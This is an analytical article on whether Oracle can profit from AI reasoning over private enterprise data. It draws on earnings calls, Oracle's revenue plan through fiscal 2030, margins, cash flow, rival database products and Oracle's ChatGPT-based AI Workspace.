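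Several things besides the risk of leaks hold companies back. Evans doubts that much of the recent growth in use has a return that a finance director could measure. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention problems among the possible reasons for Anthropic's slower quarter. By contrast, American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keep no customer data, according to Sacra. So the demand for privacy, which Ellison presents as an opportunity for Oracle, may also lead customers to cheap open-weight models that many companies can host.

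### Who would gain from cheap models

If competition drives the price of models down to the cost of running them, the money will not necessarily go to whoever supplies the database. Evans compares AI with mobile networks, which carry far more data than they did 20 years ago and take in a trillion dollars a year. But the operators' share prices have stayed flat, because companies that built services on top of the networks captured the value.

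Customers are among the most likely winners. A bank that owns useful records would pay less to analyse them, and would keep the saving unless its database supplier could raise prices. Dubach also expects gains for chipmakers, cloud companies, and application makers that build AI into the work of a particular industry. Model developers are trying to become application makers too. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product.

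Evans's other comparison, which is more awkward for Oracle, is that models may come to resemble databases, with millions of them in use and the value "in what you build on top". Oracle has nevertheless made good money from databases for decades, partly because switching to another one is slow and expensive. That difficulty would protect Oracle's existing revenue whatever models cost. It would not by itself bring in new revenue from AI, since Anthropic, for example, already offers connectors that link Claude to a customer's own files and applications.

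Oracle could also gain by selling applications and renting out computers. But its rental customers include OpenAI and xAI, which would find it harder to pay Oracle if a price war wiped out the profits on models.

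## How analysts and investors judged Oracle's claim to this market

Oracle's shares rose by nearly 36% in one session after it reported results in September 2025, according to *Strong Cloud and Infrastructure growth, while RPO explodes over 350% for Oracle*. Ellison made his forecast about inference the same day, but the bigger news was that remaining performance obligations (RPO), contracted revenue Oracle has not yet delivered, had grown by $317 billion in three months to $455 billion.

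Safra Catz credited contracts with AI companies such as OpenAI, xAI and Meta, and with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Such customers mainly rent computing power. Cloud databases, which are closer to what Ellison was describing, were bringing in nearly $2.8 billion a year, or about $14 billion over five years at that rate. Investors who bought the shares that day were probably betting on the rental contracts.

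### Few questions about private data

John DiFucci of Guggenheim Securities said on Oracle's September call that he was "blown away" by the forecasts, and that he had told his old team to pay attention because this was "a career event". He asked what was behind the forecasts besides training, and Ellison answered first with the demand for inference capacity and then with private data. DiFucci congratulated him and didn't question either point.

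Of the five analysts on that call, only Alex Zukin of Wolfe Research asked directly about reasoning over company records. He asked how soon large customers would start and whether Oracle's shortage of computing power would hold them back. Ellison replied that everyone wanted it and that demand would be "insatiable", but gave no dates. Nobody had mentioned a margin, but Zukin concluded that it sounded like "very high margin AI revenue".

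Six analysts asked questions on Oracle's December call, when Ellison made his strongest claim for private data. Five asked mostly about money. Only Tyler Radke of Citi asked about selling databases, and he wanted to know whether Oracle could add databases to its AI customers' orders, as older cloud companies had done.

Analysts discussed the subject a little more in their written research. CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* linked Oracle's database forecast to its ability to vectorise private data and its partnerships with other cloud providers. Futurum Research's *Oracle Q4 FY 2026* (2026) mentioned database growth but attributed Oracle's faster growth mainly to demand for AI infrastructure. Futurum is not a disinterested judge of technology companies, because it sells them research and advice.

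### Who pays for the data centres

Later results offer some evidence on Ellison's claim to Mark Moerdler of Bernstein that fast networks would keep Oracle's training business from becoming a commodity. *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026) cites Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, as saying that customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips in the summer of 2026, and that Oracle renewed or resold expiring capacity for 20% more than before. But commodities also become more expensive in a shortage, so the higher price may have little to do with Oracle's networks.

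Brad Sills of Bank of America questioned how quickly Oracle could supply what it had sold. Oracle's deliveries of data centre capacity have sped up, from close to 400 megawatts in the quarter it reported in December 2025 to 850 in the quarter it reported in September 2026, despite delays at sites in Wisconsin and New Mexico.

Brent Thill of Jefferies asked in December what Oracle would have to do to a data centre if a large customer could not pay. Magouyrk said that Oracle could transfer the machines to another customer within hours, and that customers usually had new capacity running in two or three days. But if a customer the size of OpenAI ran out of money, other AI companies would quite likely be cutting back too, and Oracle might have to accept a much lower price, even if the transfer were that quick.

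On the same call, Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked how much Oracle would have to raise. Magouyrk said that many analysts expected more than $100 billion and that Oracle would need less, perhaps substantially less. In slides published in June, Oracle (2026) reported that it had raised $48 billion in fiscal 2026 and expected to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027. The total of about $88 billion is close to the analysts' figure, although Oracle may have raised some of it before Magouyrk spoke.

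Oracle's shares fell 11% on 11 December, the day after the call. The company had raised its forecast of capital spending for the year by about $15 billion, from $35 billion in September, and had spent $10 billion more in the quarter than its operations brought in. For investors, Ellison's prediction that private data would be a bigger business than training did not outweigh this spending. In June 2026 the shares fell another 9% in late trading after Oracle said it would borrow more, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats*.

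### What Oracle's own plan implies

Two days after Ellison's October 2025 keynote, Oracle gave investors annual forecasts through fiscal 2030. Magouyrk (2025), in *Financial Analyst Meeting*, covered OCI and the two products central to Ellison's argument, the AI Database and the AI Data Platform. Kehring (2025), in *Oracle Financial Analyst Meeting*, gave the totals for the whole company. All amounts below are in billions of dollars.

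| Fiscal year | AI Database and AI Data Platform | OCI | Database line as a share of OCI | Oracle's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 2.4 | 10 | 24% | 57 |
| 2026 | 3 | 18 | 17% | 67 |
| 2027 | 4.3 | 34 | 13% | 85 |
| 2028 | 8.2 | 77 | 11% | 130 |
| 2029 | 13.5 | 129 | 10% | 185 |
| 2030 | 20 | 166 | 12% | 225 |

The database line's average yearly growth is (20 / 2.4)^(1/5) − 1, or 53%, and the same calculation for OCI gives 75%. Oracle was therefore telling investors that its database business would grow quickly but that the company as a whole would come to depend much more on renting out computers. The plan's one sign of the shift Ellison predicted is that the database line outgrows OCI in the last year, by 48% to 29%, after growing more slowly in every earlier year.

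In June 2025, Ellison estimated that moving database customers to the cloud would bring in at least $50 billion, but he didn't say by when. In its plan, Oracle expected less than half that amount by 2030, even with the AI Data Platform included.

Oracle appears to count the database line inside OCI. In its March 2026 results, it labelled cloud database revenue "IaaS", its term for cloud infrastructure, and Magouyrk's slides show database work as part of OCI's enterprise business. If the database line were separate, revenue from everything else Oracle sells would have to fall from about $45 billion in 2025 to $39 billion in 2030, even though Oracle expected its applications to grow faster.

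Databases would make up a larger share of OCI's profit than of its revenue. Magouyrk put the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of a service, at 65–80% for enterprise customers and 30–40% for AI infrastructure. In his example, an AI data centre brings in $60 billion over six years and costs $39 billion, leaving $21 billion, or 35%. If the $20 billion of database revenue in 2030 earns the enterprise margin and the rest of OCI earns the AI margin, databases would supply 18–27% of OCI's gross profit from 12% of its revenue. The actual share would be somewhat lower, because Oracle also earns higher margins on some of OCI's other customers than on AI companies. So Zukin was probably right about the margins, but most of the profit would still come from renting out computers.

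None of this measures the market for reasoning over private data. The database line includes ordinary databases that customers move to the cloud without using AI, and Oracle earned the first $2.4 billion before it launched the AI Data Platform. The line also excludes sales by Microsoft and Snowflake, as well as what a law firm pays OpenAI to analyse its contracts. If OpenAI's model runs in an Oracle data centre, Oracle receives only rent. The private-data market could therefore be enormous even if Oracle's database revenue is small, because other companies could win it.

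### Results since the plan

Oracle matched its plan for fiscal 2026, which ended in May, with revenue of $67.4 billion and quarterly cloud infrastructure revenue that added up to about $18 billion. In the following quarter, infrastructure revenue more than doubled to $7.4 billion and RPO reached $664 billion, according to Oracle's (2026) September results. The company now expects at least $90 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027, $5 billion more than it had planned.

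Oracle's database business is growing more slowly. Cloud database revenue rose by 32%, 30% and 35% in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. Those rates exceeded the 25% growth required in the first year of the plan, but the plan requires 43% in fiscal 2027 and 91% in fiscal 2028. Some of the growth also replaces older revenue. Oracle's software revenue fell by 3% in the latest quarter, which the company attributed to customers moving from their own machines to the cloud.

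Oracle prefers to quote the growth of its "multicloud" database business, which runs Oracle databases inside the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Growth was 1,529% in the quarter reported in September 2025 and had slowed to 353% a year later. Such growth is possible only from a small base. In the quarter when multicloud revenue grew by 531%, total cloud database revenue grew by 35%. Unless the rest of that business shrank, multicloud had made up no more than about 7% of the total a year earlier.

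Oracle's extra revenue has so far brought little extra gross profit. According to OpenCapital (2026), a financial data site, gross profit in the last quarter of fiscal 2026 was only 4.7% higher than a year earlier, while revenue was 20.6% higher. Oracle therefore made about 16 cents of gross profit on each additional dollar of sales, well below the 30–40% margin Magouyrk had promised for AI infrastructure. He had warned in December that margins would be lower while Oracle was still building, so the shortfall may be temporary.

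Oracle's free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was about −$24 billion for fiscal 2026, by OpenCapital's figures, and its debt reached $160 billion. Free cash flow in the latest quarter was −$5 billion. Oracle also sold $20 billion of new shares, which reduced existing shareholders' percentage ownership of the company.

In October 2026, Oracle forecast revenue of at least $225 billion for fiscal 2030, the same total it had forecast a year earlier, with an operating margin above 40% (Oracle, 2026). dpa-AFX's *Oracle peilt dank KI-Boom hohes Wachstum an* (2026) reported that Oracle expected to need less outside capital and to fund its own growth from fiscal 2029. The shares rose on the outlook and the prospect of positive free cash flow, according to dpa-AFX's *Oracle Shares Gain On Long-term Outlook, Plans For Positive Free Cash Flow* (2026). As in 2025, investors were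 mainly responding to the infrastructure business and its cost.

### Does Oracle hold most of the data?

Ellison's claim that Oracle databases hold most of the world's valuable private records is hard to check because nobody counts such records by value. Catz also gave no figure when she said in September 2025 that Oracle databases were "still the bulk of the enterprise market by a lot". If she meant revenue, "by a lot" is doubtful, because Microsoft and Amazon have database businesses of comparable size.

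Revenue is a poor guide to where companies keep their data. PostgreSQL, a very widely used database, is free, so a company can keep its most important records in it without paying a licence fee. Oracle is expensive, and customers tend to use it for systems that must not fail, such as bank ledgers and telephone billing. This helps Ellison's case, because those records are worth more than most.

There are large exceptions, though. Epic, the medical records company that Ellison named as a competitor in September, runs its main system on an InterSystems database, and SAP's current finance software works only with SAP's own database. Oracle's software plausibly holds more high-value data than any other supplier's, which is roughly what Ellison claimed in September 2025. There is no good public evidence for his claim in June, October and December that it holds most of that data.

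### Can rivals do the same?

In reply to Radke, Ellison said that "none of the other large-scale databases" had made their contents available to AI models as Oracle had. This claim is hard to defend. MongoDB added vector search to its cloud database in 2023, the year before Oracle did. By the time Ellison spoke, Microsoft had built vectors into SQL Server, and Amazon and Google offered vector search in several of their databases. Snowflake and Databricks, which store company data for analysis, sold vector search and tools that turn plain English into queries.

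These products differ in ways that matter to a bank. Snowflake and Databricks mostly hold copies of records from other systems, so the data may be out of date and the customer has to set the access rules again. Oracle can search the original records under the rules that already protect them, but SQL Server can do the same for the records it holds, and MongoDB for the applications built on it. Oracle's advantage is greatest for customers whose important data is already in Oracle, and those customers would avoid a migration by staying.

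In its September 2026 results, Oracle wrote that a competitor, the American data analysis company Palantir, "pioneered the use of AI on private enterprise data". Palantir did this by writing an ontology for each customer, a description of what the customer's records mean and how they relate to each other. Oracle says its AI Data Platform now creates ontologies automatically, which would make them much cheaper. If so, descriptions of the data have been scarce as well as the data itself, and a company can supply those descriptions without owning the database.

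Oracle has responded to its rivals by trying to be available wherever its customers are. By September 2026 it had placed its database in 70 regions of other companies' clouds. It also says its AI Data Platform can read data stored outside Oracle, and co-chief executive Mike Sicilia gave MongoDB and Snowflake as examples. A bank that prefers Microsoft's cloud can keep its Oracle database there, so it has one less reason to leave Oracle. But the bank may then use the models Microsoft sells, in which case Oracle would earn money from the database and little or nothing from the inference.

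Competitors can also read data held in Oracle databases, just as Oracle can read data held in theirs. Google and Amazon sell services that copy records out of Oracle databases, and Databricks can query an Oracle database without copying the data out first. A customer could use any of these to reason over Oracle-held data with a competitor's tools.

### ChatGPT as the way in

Oracle announced AI Workspace at its conference in October 2026, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Magouyrk on stage. 方 (2026) reports in *OpenAI與甲骨文深化合作 ChatGPT融入企業應用提升營運* that the product is an AI agent that uses ChatGPT as its interface and draws on Oracle's business applications, its AI Database and OCI. Employees can ask ChatGPT for information from these systems or have it carry out tasks in them.

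A year earlier, Ellison had complained that nobody had shown him a ChatGPT for private data, and had promised that Oracle would be first. He had offered customers a choice of models, but Oracle's product for this is now built around one developer's models. This suggests that Oracle thinks employees care which AI they use, even if the models are close in ability.

The arrangement gives each company part of the customer relationship. Oracle keeps the records and the rules on who may see them. It can also sell OpenAI's products, and its bundle for smaller businesses combines ChatGPT Business with $12,000 a year in OCI credit. Another new Oracle tool tracks what a customer spends on AI from Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic, so Oracle evidently expects customers to buy from several suppliers.

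OpenAI provides the interface that employees use all day. Oracle's own staff already work this way, according to Newsroom America's *Oracle Deploys ChatGPT and Codex to 130,000 Employees* (2026), which is based on material from OpenAI. Employees describe the result they want, and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, decides which internal systems to call and returns a report. One user found that the numbers exactly matched those from the old manual process.

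An employee who works this way has little reason to know which database an answer came from. If the company later moved some records from Oracle to PostgreSQL, it could connect ChatGPT to the new database, and the employee might not notice. The cost of moving records still protects Oracle, as it did before AI, but OpenAI can connect ChatGPT to other companies' databases even if no customers leave Oracle.
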